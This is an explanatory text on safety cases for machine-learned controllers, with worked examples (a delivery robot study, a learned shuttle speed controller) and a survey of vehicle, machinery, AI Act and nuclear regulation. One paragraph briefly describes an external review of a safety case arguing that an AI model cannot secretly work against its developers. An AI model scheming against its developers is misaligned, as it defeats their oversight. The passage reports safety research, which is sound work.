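The dangerous failure rate allowed for a plant's basic control system would be far too high for a car without protection layers. If a car's controller failed dangerously once in 100,000 hours and every failure killed one person, then at an average of 25 miles per hour its death rate would be about 37 times the 2013 US average for human driving. Other safeguards would have to prevent about 97% of those deaths to match human drivers. On the distillation column, the trip and the relief valve together stop 99.99% of control failures from becoming accidents, provided they are independent.

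## Combining the evidence in a safety case

The accident estimate for the distillation column combined three failure rates with an assumption that the failures are independent. The three rates and the assumption each need their own evidence. In a safety case, developers explain how they combine such evidence, so that a reviewer can see which conclusions depend on each piece.

### Claims, assumptions and evidence

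A safety case starts with a top claim about one system in one setting. Developers divide it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough to test, measure or prove, and an argument links each level of claims to the one above. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) quotes an international definition that also requires developers to state their assumptions.

Some steps in the argument are deductive and others inductive, and *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) treats this distinction as part of the method. In a deductive step, the top claim must be true if the sub-claims are true and leave no gap. Inductive evidence makes a claim only probable, as when a thousand successful braking tests are used to argue that the brakes will work next time.

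A safety case needs evidence as well as an argument structure. In *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, Bragg and Habli (2018) drew up an early safety argument for a system that keeps learning in service. The argument requires the system to be in a safe configuration, change its behaviour safely, or move safely into a fail-safe state. They left the evidence for these claims to later work.

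### AMLAS-RL and the simulated delivery vehicle

Researchers at the University of York had already published AMLAS, a method for building safety arguments about machine learning. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. They demonstrated it on a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in eight unsafe zones. Each of the six stages produces part of the argument:

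1. **Scoping.** Developers describe the system and its surroundings and decide which safety requirements the learned controller must meet. The vehicle had to reach its goal with a probability of at least 60%, spend no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions.
2. **Safety requirements.** They translate these into terms that the engineers training the controller can use. Here they needed no translation, because the controller had full control of the vehicle.
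3. **Data management.** Reinforcement learning generates its own data, so the developers plan the training and their own tests instead of collecting a dataset. A separate team writes a verification plan that the developers cannot see.
4. **Model learning.** The developers choose a reward, train the controller and test it. The vehicle earned reward for approaching its goal, and lost 0.1 for each timestep in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision.
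5. **Model verification.** The separate team carries out its plan, including tests in situations likely to cause trouble.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the controller in the whole system, test it in realistic missions and log its errors.

The results were as follows.

| Test | Reached the goal | Average timesteps in unsafe zones | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, 1,000 random trials | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
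| Verification team, 500 random trials | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verification team, 250 starts near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |
| Verification team, model checking | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |

For the last row, the team used 5,000 more trials to build a simplified probability model of the vehicle, and software calculated the results from it.

Imrie and colleagues concluded that the controller failed near the obstacle and that the developers should return to stage 3. The separate verification plan revealed this failure, which the developers' own random tests had missed, and the vehicle never reached stage 6.

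The passes in the other tests are weaker evidence than they appear. The limit of 20 timesteps applies to each mission, but the team compared it with an average. If three missions in four spent no time in unsafe zones and the fourth spent 62 timesteps there, the average would be 15.5, but a quarter of missions would break the limit. The success rates are also too close to 60% to show that the true rates reach it. For a rate of 60.8% in 500 trials, the 95% confidence interval is about 56.5% to 65%.

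The published formulas for the model checking also appear to swap two outcomes. As printed, they require the vehicle to hit the obstacle in at least 60% of missions and reach its goal in at most 10%. The reported results suggest that the team checked the right properties and that the error is only in the paper. But a reviewer has to catch this kind of mistake, because the software checks whatever formula it is given.

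All the evidence came from one simulator, which Imrie and colleagues assumed to match the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly. They plan to repeat the study with a physical robot.

### A worked argument for a shuttle's speed

The following example shows how the kinds of evidence could fit together for a readable controller. Suppose that an electric shuttle carries goods between warehouses on a private site, and that an algorithm has learned this program to control its speed:

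```
if loaded
  then 0.8*(5 - speed) + 0.02*sum(5 - speed)
  else 0.7*(5 - speed) + 0.02*sum(5 - speed)
```

The program reads the speed every half second, in metres per second, and returns an acceleration. The sum covers the last five readings. Both branches are PID controllers with a derivative gain of zero. A separate routine starts the shuttle and hands control to the program after five readings between 4 and 6 metres per second.

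The top claim is that, on the site's surveyed roads, the shuttle exceeds 7 metres per second at most once in 100,000 hours of operation. A guard brakes the shuttle if it exceeds 6.5 metres per second. The argument has six sub-claims.

The first is that the list of hazards is complete. Developers would study the site with drivers and warehouse staff, who might point out that hard braking can topple a load. They would also read the program, which uses only the speed and a signal from the load sensor, so it cannot stop for a person and another component must. Nobody can prove that the list is complete, so the evidence is that competent people searched methodically and that trials revealed no new hazards.

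The second sub-claim is that the program meets its requirements. Suppose that, to protect the load, it must never command more than 1 metre per second squared in either direction. If the true speed is between 4 and 6 and the sensor is accurate to 0.1, the largest possible command is

0.8 × 1.1 + 0.02 × 5 × 1.1 = 0.99

so the program meets this requirement. Developers still have to check that the code installed on the shuttle does the same arithmetic.

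The third is that the closed loop is safe under a stated model. In this model, the shuttle accelerates as commanded, apart from a disturbance of up to 0.5 metres per second squared due to slopes, wind and imprecise brakes. Let the error be the speed minus 5. With a perfect sensor and a loaded shuttle,

next error = 0.59 × latest error − 0.01 × (sum of the four errors before it) + 0.5 × disturbance

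If the last five errors are all between −1 and 1, the next one is at most 0.59 + 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.88 in size. The sensor error adds at most 0.045, for a total of about 0.93. The same calculation for the empty shuttle gives 0.97. The error therefore never exceeds 1 in size, and the speed stays between 4 and 6. Both branches keep the speed in this range, so switching between them is also safe.

The fourth sub-claim is that the model matches reality. Surveyors measure the slopes, and engineers compare the speed sensor with a more accurate instrument. They also measure how quickly the brakes respond, because the model assumes that commands take effect immediately. Such a delay caused the safety filter on Alan and colleagues' truck to fail.

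The fifth is that the guard is independent. It needs its own sensor, power supply and means of braking. Even separate sensors can fail together. For example, if both count wheel turns, both give false readings when the wheels slide.

The sixth is that service data confirm the assumptions. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 hours in which the guard never has to act would show that it is needed at most once in 1,000 hours, and 300 successful tests would show that it fails at most once in 100 uses. If the guard is independent, multiplying the two bounds gives the required rate of once in 100,000 hours. The confidence is at least 90%, because each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong. Using operating hours alone would take 300,000 hours without a failure, as for a plant's control system.

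The logs should also record every speed above 6, even if the guard does not act. The proof rules out such speeds, so if one appears, either an assumption is false or something has broken.

The table shows how much a readable program contributes to each sub-claim.

| Sub-claim | What reading the program adds | Evidence if reading were all one had |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard list is complete | Shows which inputs the program uses and lacks | Some |
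| The program meets its requirements | Allows a check by hand | Most of what is needed |
| The closed loop is safe under the model | Makes the proof short enough to follow | None, because the program contains no model |
| The model matches reality | Nothing | None |
| The guard is independent | Shows which signals to compare with the guard's | None, because wiring and shared faults are outside the text |
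| Service data confirm the assumptions | Helps to explain an unexpected speed | None |

With a neural network, developers would need software for the second and third sub-claims, but the work on the last three would be much the same.

### Arguing that a controller is interpretable

Developers who rely on readability also need evidence that the right people can understand the controller. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, published an argument pattern, or reusable template, for this. Its top claim is that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. Developers first decide why they need interpretability, and then support three claims:

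- **Right method.** The explanation gives the kind of understanding needed and matches how the model really works.
- **Right context.** It reaches the right people, in the right setting, at the right time.
- **Right format.** Those people can understand it.

Ward and Habli use the example of a DeepMind system that diagnoses eye disease. One neural network turns a scan into a map of the eye's tissues, and a second uses the map to make a diagnosis. Doctors see the map alongside each diagnosis. Ward and Habli accept this as a faithful explanation of the system's overall logic, because the diagnosis depends on the map. Neither network is interpretable on its own, however, so a doctor who follows the two steps may still not know why the first network drew a particular boundary.

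For the shuttle, the "right method" claim is easy to support if the readable program is the one installed, but the "right format" claim is harder. In Siu and colleagues' experiment, people often misjudged explicit rules for a robot, so calling a program readable is not evidence that reviewers can find its faults. To test this, developers could plant faults in copies of the program and count how many the reviewers find. They could also ask accident investigators to reconstruct a command from a log.

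The purpose of interpretability determines which test matters. Ward's *Interpretability requirements* distinguishes projects that must explain accidents afterwards from those that must predict behaviour because an accident would be unacceptable. Guidance quoted in *Ethical Assurance* (2021) requires developers to link interpretability requirements clearly to safety outcomes. Without that link, a team could complete Ward and Habli's whole pattern and still have no argument that the machine is safe. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) concludes that explanation methods are valuable but not sufficient. Ward and Habli had not yet tested their pattern with practitioners.

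### Which evidence lapses after a change

A safety argument is valid only while its assumptions hold. The shuttle's proof is short enough to show how three kinds of change affect it.

Gentler control can make the proof fail. Suppose retraining lowers the empty shuttle's main gain from 0.7 to 0.5. The program then corrects disturbances too weakly, so the largest possible next error rises from 0.97 to 1.06 and the proof fails.

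Replacing the speed sensor with one that is accurate only to 0.3 metres per second also invalidates the proof, although the program stays the same. The empty shuttle's next error could reach 1.05. The largest command for the loaded shuttle rises to 1.17, which violates the requirement that protects the load.

On a new site with a long 10% descent, gravity adds about 0.98 metres per second squared, nearly twice the assumed disturbance. The empty shuttle would settle at about 6.2 metres per second. The guard would not act, so a record of its interventions would not reveal the problem.

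| Sub-claim | After retraining | After a sensor swap | On a new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Review new inputs and branches | Review new sensor faults | Repeat the study |
| Program requirements | Check again | Recalculate with the new error | Still valid if the requirements are the same |
| Closed loop | Prove again | Prove again | Prove again if any bound changes |
| Model | Mostly still valid | Measure the new sensor | Survey the roads and test the brakes |
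| Guard | Check that the inputs are still separate | Check for shared faults | Repeat the braking tests |
| Service data | Restart the count of guard interventions | Restart the count | Restart the count |

After retraining the controller, developers can still use some service data, such as logs of road slopes and sensor errors, because these logs describe the site and the shuttle. The list of hazards that depend on the learned controller helps to show which other parts of the safety case to reassess.

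Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that a supplier can update an AI model without notice, so the company using it cannot assume that the version it assessed is still running. The shuttle avoids this problem if its controller is a fixed program stored on board rather than one that calls an outside model.

*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) contrasts the traditional safety case, which engineers complete before approval and seldom change, with one that engineers update using operating data. On the traditional view, if the argument has to change after operation begins, it was invalid from the start. Regular updates are more realistic for a controller that engineers retrain every few months, but developers must not simply rewrite an assumption to fit each surprise. For example, if the shuttle reaches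 6.2 metres per second, raising the limit in the document does not make that speed safe.

### The Nimrod safety case and paper safety

People who write a safety case are trying to show that a system is safe, so they may notice supporting evidence more readily than problems. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The inquiry, excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, found that the safety case had missed the key dangers.

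The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. According to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books, many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the inquiry, criticised a culture of "paper safety", with long and obscure documents, too little input from operators and audits that checked only the process.

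The inquiry recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" to change this attitude. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) report in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the UK defence ministry considered and rejected the idea. They argue that a safety case should guide decisions from the start of development until the system is retired. A document written just before release can only justify choices engineers have already made.

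A more direct remedy for confirmation bias is to record reasons why the argument might be wrong, which specialists call defeaters. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends searching for them systematically and keeping both the objections and the answers in the case. For the shuttle, three defeaters might be:

- The load signal could stick. The proof answers this, because either branch keeps the speed between 4 and 6.
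- A sliding wheel could mislead both speed sensors. The developers could answer this by giving the guard a sensor that does not use the wheels.
- Wet leaves could weaken the brakes. Until somebody tests this, the shuttle should not run on roads covered in leaves.

Outside reviewers are also useful because they may think of defeaters that would otherwise go unrecorded. *Assurance 2.0* warns that reviewers usually arrive late in development. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) adds that developers often assume reviewers know the system as well as they do, and that reviewers may have to piece the argument together from many documents. The Nimrod safety case missed the main dangers despite having an independent adviser, the company QinetiQ.

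Reviewers may do better if they have to argue the opposite case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how a team examined a safety case arguing that an AI model could not secretly work against its developers. After checking its logic and evidence, the team developed three structured arguments against it. For the shuttle, a reviewer could try to build the strongest case that it will exceed 7 metres per second.

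A safety case can also make missing evidence obvious. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) reports on an obstacle detector for a driverless regional train. The project team worked through 22 concerns about AI and found suitable methods for many of them, but could not demonstrate that it had dealt with four: differences between synthetic and real images, unreliable behaviour in rare situations, uncertainty in the model's outputs, and changes in the data during service. A regulator can use this list to decide what evidence to ask for next.

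### Can anyone measure confidence in the argument?

Even a careful reviewer may struggle to judge how much confidence a whole argument deserves. Some researchers assign a number to each piece of evidence and calculate confidence in the top claim from those numbers. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 such techniques for NASA and found that nine of them gave implausible results in some cases.

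In one test, the argument covered 21 hazards and the calculated confidence was 0.80. Graydon and Holloway then supposed that the evidence for one hazard was almost worthless, and the figure fell only to 0.77. When they also relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, it fell to 0.08, although the system and the evidence had not changed. With another technique, reducing confidence that the hazard list was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence in safety only from 90% to 86%.

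The empirical support found for these techniques was thin. In one experiment, 31 master's students judged short arguments, and a technique's predictions differed from their judgements by about as much as the students' repeated judgements differed from each other. But the researchers had used the students' answers both to set up the technique and to test it. A survey about another technique measured only what 21 safety experts expected of it. Thirteen agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, and the other eight were neutral.

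These results still allow calculations about physical failures. The shuttle's bound of once in 100,000 hours comes from counted hours and tests, and anyone can check its assumptions, but a figure of 80% confidence in a hazard study has no comparable basis.

Practitioners seem to share these doubts. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases, recruiting them through the researchers' own professional networks. Participants most often used review, defeaters (reasons an argument might be wrong) and checklists, and they preferred qualitative methods to numerical ones. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) keep probability as one of four perspectives on confidence, alongside logical soundness, the search for counter-arguments and the risks that remain.

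### Do safety cases make systems safer?

There is little direct evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, found that the support consists largely of interviews, literature reviews and accounts of successful projects. All three have worked on safety-case methods, so they had no obvious reason to understate the evidence. They also note that most safety activities lack direct evidence, because accidents are rare and companies seldom share their data.

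A safety case is best compared with what engineers would otherwise do with the same time and money. Habli and colleagues outline a study of aircraft software that would compare an explicit safety case, a detailed hazard log, and the records that an established software standard requires. Researchers would first measure whether engineers understood the hazards better, and then count software-related safety events over five years.

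Habli and colleagues suggest that the benefit could depend on how new the system is. A more rigorous argument might add little for conventional wheel-braking software in a piloted aircraft, but it might prevent incidents in an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself. A learned controller is closer to the second example, since there is less experience of how it fails. They did not carry out the study, and they doubt that industry would pay for it.

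## What regulators and standards require

Vehicle regulators have put safety cases at the centre of the first worldwide rules on automated driving, although there is little direct evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Rules for plants and machinery rely more on limiting what a learned component is allowed to do.

### One set of requirements in two UN texts

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum that sets international vehicle standards, adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. Both apply to systems that do all the driving within a stated operational design domain, including systems that can prompt a person in the car to take over. Separate rules cover cruise control and other driver aids.

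UN Regulation No. 185 and the global technical regulation (GTR) are separate texts because countries check cars in two ways. In the European Union and Japan, an authority has to approve each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. In the United States and Canada, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them afterwards. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), by lawyers at the firm Covington, Regulation No. 185 is binding in the countries that apply it, and they accept each other's approvals. The GTR is a template, and each country decides whether to put it into national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that countries in the treaty behind the GTR should start that process, and give WP.29 written reasons if they find they cannot adopt it.

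Mutual recognition makes other countries rely on a single authority's judgement. During the negotiations, Switzerland asked whether the rules on an authority's competence also bind authorities that only accept approvals from abroad. UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records the United Kingdom's reply that they bind only the authority that grants the approval. A country could therefore have to admit a car based on a safety case that none of its own officials is qualified to assess.

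### The evidence a manufacturer has to supply

A manufacturer must show that its system is free of unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass marks.

The safety management system is the set of procedures a company uses to find and control risks, from the first design until the last car leaves service. An outside auditor checks it, and how demanding the audit will be depends partly on guidance that the negotiators are still completing. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises their documents, describes two proposals from July 2026. One would drop the expectation that companies actively develop competence through structured training, and have the auditor check that training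 plans exist and are kept up to date. The other would no longer expect communication channels to be "effective", only to exist. An auditor who checks only that plans and channels exist could pass a company whose staff ignore both, which is close to what Haddon-Cave criticised after the Nimrod accident.

Test results must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. The authority assesses whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions and whether the test environments are suitable. Sidley notes that it may also demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. The safety case brings the test results together. The type-approval authority reviews the safety case under Regulation No. 185, while each country chooses the assessor under the GTR.

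The comparison with a competent and careful driver has no fixed numerical threshold. A proposed amendment in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls it a general concept and leaves each manufacturer to explain how it applies it. No method counts as better than another. One possible method is to use a model driver, such as the one in the UN's earlier regulation on automated lane keeping, No. 157. When another car cuts in, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the danger and a further 0.75 seconds to start braking, so at 20 metres per second the car travels 23 metres before the brakes come on. A manufacturer could test its controller on the same cut-ins and show that it avoids every collision the model driver avoids. Another manufacturer might compare crash rates instead, despite the lack of good figures for sober, attentive drivers. Two cars could therefore meet the same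 standard with evidence that an assessor cannot compare.

After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its cars and report significant safety events. The cars must also carry a data recorder. Crashes are too rare to give quick warning of a problem, so the European Commission has proposed indicators that respond earlier, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead. GlobalAutoRegs reports a test on recordings of ordinary drivers that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance scored 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, which means it ranked a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time.

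An indicator that correlates with crashes is of limited use for predicting individual ones, because crashes are rare. If it flags 80% of drives that end in a crash and 20% of those that do not, and 1 drive in 100,000 ends in a crash, it raises about 25,000 false alarms for every crash it flags. The indicator could still show that a fleet has started following other vehicles more closely since its last software update, which is a good reason to investigate.

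NHTSA lists requirements for driving performance, interaction with users, safety management, testing, the safety case and monitoring, but none for interpretability. Siddartha Khastgir, quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), calls the rules technology neutral. The same requirements apply to a readable program and a network that nobody can interpret, so readability helps a manufacturer only where it makes part of the safety case easier to support.

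### In force before the guidance is ready

The GTR took effect as a template when WP.29 voted for it, but Regulation No. 185 enters into force later. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives the countries in the 1958 treaty six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. Otherwise it enters into force on adoption, around 30 January 2027 at the earliest. UN News had given an earlier date, reporting in June that the rules would enter into force in about a month. The regulation will not bind countries that object or that give notice that they will not apply it yet.

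Authorities may have to judge the first applications without official guidance. The draft guidance explains how to define an operational design domain, structure a safety case and decide which events to report. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the responsible working party sent the draft to WP.29 in September 2026 for discussion in November and possible adoption in March 2027. Some countries had wanted the guidance sooner, but others feared that changing the timetable would disrupt their own consultations.

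The regulation itself also has gaps. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of a British paper, some requirements have no matching assessment provision, and some assessment provisions match no requirement. The paper raises the question of whether to align, simplify or remove the assessment section. Until negotiators settle this, two authorities could check different things and both believe they have followed the text.

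The negotiators have until January 2029 to deliver draft changes in a second phase of work, and several of the topics correspond to failures already seen on the road. Among them are how cars treat priority vehicles, the safe state a car should reach after a collision or fault, and remote assistance, including what a car should do when expected help does not arrive. The group has also left open how to treat a car that stops where another vehicle then hits it. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), welcomed the rules but said they should not count as "the definitive validation of this technology".

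### Networks that drive end to end, and frequent updates

During the negotiations in September 2022, France argued that transparency is the basis of trust in AI and that authorities must be able to check that such systems work properly, according to UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). At the same meeting, the FIA favoured narrow AI trained on labelled examples and called this a conservative position. Carmakers later argued that the existing rules still worked for the AI then used in vehicles. Canada replied, according to UNECE, that requirements should stay technology neutral, and that view prevailed.

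Some developers now use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from camera images to steering. In October 2026, Japan reopened the question of whether these end-to-end systems need requirements of their own. GlobalAutoRegs summarises Japan's three concerns: outsiders can see little of how the systems decide, their behaviour can be hard to reproduce, and investigators may not find the cause of an accident. Japan proposed first to list the problems, then to discuss whether separate requirements are needed, and only then to amend the rules. UNECE lists the subject on the agenda for a meeting in The Hague on 7 to 11 December 2026.

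Japan's concerns are mostly about what happens after a failure. If a network drives past a school bus, a recorder can show what the cameras saw and what the car did, but engineers may be unable to tell which part of the training to correct. They can still retrain the network on similar scenes and test it again. That may fix the fault without revealing its cause, leaving the tests as the only evidence that it will not return in a slightly different scene.

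Regulators also disagree about how to treat retraining. UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) advises that AI updates should not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that manufacturers run an AI management system, meaning an audited set of procedures for data, training, testing and changes. It listed as one advantage that authorities would not have to re-approve model updates.

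The argument for the Dutch proposal is that a company may replace its software several times a year, and slow approval would also delay corrections. Waymo's school-bus fault shows the proposal's danger, because the engineers might in good faith have classed the change that caused it as minor. Under either approach, public safety would have depended on whether Waymo's own tests included a long enough encounter with a stopped bus.

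The United Kingdom has also raised the possibility of approving a driving system separately from the vehicle, as authorities already do with tyres and lights. A supplier could then have its learned controller assessed once for many vehicle models. GlobalAutoRegs lists the difficulties: some requirements are hard to divide between the supplier and the vehicle manufacturer, a supplier might withhold information, and legal responsibility could become unclear. The same controller can also be safe in one vehicle and unsafe in another with slower brakes, so the British paper suggests that validation should still take place in vehicles.

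### The United States and China

The United States helped write the GTR, but it had no federal safety standard for automated driving in force when Inside Global Tech surveyed the rules in May 2026. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, supported the GTR but listed issues to resolve before the country could apply it. One legal obstacle is that the statute that gives NHTSA its powers requires a safety standard to be practicable and stated in objective terms, and a requirement to convince an assessor does not fit that description well.

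American rulemaking is moving towards tests. An entry in the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda describes a plan to seek comment on how to assess automated driving. NHTSA expects to identify skills an automated vehicle must have and check each with objective, repeatable tests. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the administration wants requirements for how such vehicles behave on the road.

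Repeatable tests treat all manufacturers alike, and anyone can check the result. But developers can train their controllers for a published test. A learned controller could master fifty listed manoeuvres and still fail at a slight variation, as the falsification experiments suggest. Randomly varying the speeds and distances within each test would make it harder to train for, but would also make the test somewhat less repeatable.

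For now, much of the American approach is voluntary. In October 2026, NHTSA told the UN group that it is updating its guidance chapter by chapter and will take comments until at least 31 July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists fifteen possible chapters, on topics including safety cases, safety management, remote assistance, advanced testing methods and behaviour after a crash, but none is on interpretability. NHTSA has also asked for comments on interim guidance for exemptions that let companies deploy automated vehicles commercially (NHTSA, 2026).

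The order covered by NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) requires companies to report the most severe crashes within five days and less severe ones monthly. These reports would not include a car driving around a school bus without touching anyone, because that is not a crash.

China is going further than the GTR. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the government is preparing mandatory national standards with more detailed technical requirements, along with rules on training and informing users. The GTR could therefore lead to voluntary guidance in one large market and detailed mandatory standards in another.

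### Voluntary standards for road vehicles

Engineers building the evidence for an approval often follow industry standards. Four are especially relevant to learned controllers.

| Standard | What it deals with | Evidence it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Harm caused by faults in electronics or software | Hazard analysis, hardware failure rates, checks at each development stage |
| ISO 21448 | Harm caused by a system that works as designed but copes badly with a situation | A search for situations that trigger hazardous behaviour, and tests for unknown ones |
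| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors of AI components in vehicles | Safety requirements for data, training and testing, with an argument that links them |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for an autonomous product as a whole | A safety case that covers a long list of prompts, and an independent assessment |

The Uber crash in Tempe shows why ISO 26262, which covers hazards caused by malfunctions, is not enough for automated driving. The software delayed braking for one second because its designers intended it to, so the delay was not a malfunction. ISO 21448 covers hazards of this kind. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both standards to AI.

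ISO 26262 requires the design and code of each software unit to be readable, among other qualities. This requirement was intended for hand-written software. A neural network can meet it trivially, because the code that multiplies its weights is short and clear, but the network's behaviour depends on the weights. The code of a learned PID program, by contrast, contains the control law, so a reviewer can read it directly.

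### IEC 61508 and the classes of AI use

IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety functions, says very little about AI. Its 2010 edition has one row on AI in a table of software design techniques. The row recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2, 3 and 4, the three most demanding reliability bands. A developer who does so anyway has to justify it to the assessor. At SIL 1, the standard makes no recommendation for or against the technique.

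This row does not ban AI in safety functions, though engineers sometimes read it that way, and it does not mention learned controllers. The rest of the standard is a bigger obstacle because it calls for developers to derive software from a specification and verify it step by step. An informative annex also lists simplicity and understandability among the properties of good software design. A short learned program has an advantage here because, once its numbers are fixed, an assessor can review it like any other program.

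ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, tries to fill the gap. It sorts AI in two ways. The first is by where the AI is used:

- **Level A:** inside a safety-related system while it operates
- **Level B:** only as a tool for developing such a system
- **Level C:** outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly
- **Level D:** outside the safety function and separated well enough not to affect it

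Levels A and B each have two grades, depending on whether the AI can make decisions automatically. The report also sorts AI technology by how well engineers can check it. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, nobody can yet identify an adequate set of methods.

The learned controller on the Yokkaichi distillation column probably belongs at level C, because the trip is separate but a bad controller would make it act more often. A neural network that decided when to trip the column would be at level A, and in Class II at best. A fixed PID program found by a learning algorithm could arguably be in Class I even at level A. Readability matters in this scheme because it can move a component into a class that existing methods cover.

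The report treats transparency and explainability as one of several risk factors, along with the degree of automation and the complexity of the surroundings. It also describes remedies like those covered earlier, such as a supervising function that keeps an AI component within safe limits. As a technical report, it sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a product to it. ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor, TS 22440, that would contain requirements.

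### European law on machinery and AI

The EU Machinery Regulation is binding and applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers assess the conformity of most machinery themselves. However, an independent organisation, called a notified body, must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and such systems when they are built into a machine.

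For machines with self-evolving behaviour that are designed to work with some autonomy, the manufacturer has to ensure that

- the machine does not act beyond its defined task and movement space
- software-based safety systems record data on their safety-related decisions, which are kept for a year
- people can correct the machine at any time to keep it safe

None of these requirements amounts to interpretability. A log can record that a robot stopped because a network's output crossed a threshold, but not why the output rose. The first requirement is easier to meet with a mechanical limit or an independent guard than with any property of the learned controller.

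The phrase "self-evolving" clearly covers a machine that keeps learning at the customer's site, but it is unclear whether it also covers a network that the manufacturer trains once and then freezes. Such a network does not evolve after delivery, although its behaviour came from machine learning. If the phrase excludes frozen networks, most learned safety components on the market today could be exempt from the compulsory assessment.

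The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring interpretability. Providers of high-risk AI systems must make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The people supervising a system must be able to understand its limits and override it. High-risk systems include AI safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as these utilities, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

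This duty concerns a system's outputs more than its inner workings. Clear information about what a warning means and how often it is wrong might satisfy the duty for a network that warns of dangerous water pressure. A controller that only saves energy in the pumps may not count as a safety component. The Act applies to cars only indirectly, since the EU intends to bring the Act's principles into vehicle rules. The EU already approves fully automated vehicles under a separate regulation, which requires manufacturers to supplement tests with documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk.

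### The UK's nuclear regulator

British nuclear law requires the operator of a site to show in a safety case that it has reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The law does not list permitted technologies. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) decides whether the case is good enough. An operator that cannot satisfy ONR may be unable to proceed, so the process is binding even though ONR's technical guidance is not.

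For safety systems that depend on computers, ONR expects developers to show that they built the system to a high standard, and expects people independent of them to examine and test the finished product. The first requirement is harder to meet with learned components, because the usual evidence of good work, such as tracing each line of code to a requirement, does not exist for a network's weights. Independent testing then has to provide more of the evidence, but the number of failure-free tests needed quickly becomes impractical as the reliability claim becomes more demanding.

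ONR has explored AI with companies in a trial that included a robot working in a hazardous space. In 2024, it published joint principles with the American and Canadian nuclear regulators. The three regulators advise developers to consider how serious an AI failure would be and how much the AI can do without a person. An AI system that suggests which pipe to inspect next therefore needs much less supporting evidence than one that moves radioactive material. Explanations of the AI's behavior can contribute to the safety case, but an operator could also rely on barriers that work regardless of what the AI does.

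### Judging behaviour or limiting authority

| Rule | Is it binding? | Who judges the evidence? | Does it ask for interpretability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Yes, where countries apply it | Type-approval authority | Not among its main requirements |
| GTR No. 26 | Only through national law | Each country decides | Not among its main requirements |
| ISO 26262 | No | Reviewers with some independence | Asks for readable code |
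| IEC 61508 | Not by itself, but regulators treat it as good practice | Assessor with some independence | Lists understandable design as desirable |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No | Nobody, as it is guidance | Treats lack of transparency as a risk factor |
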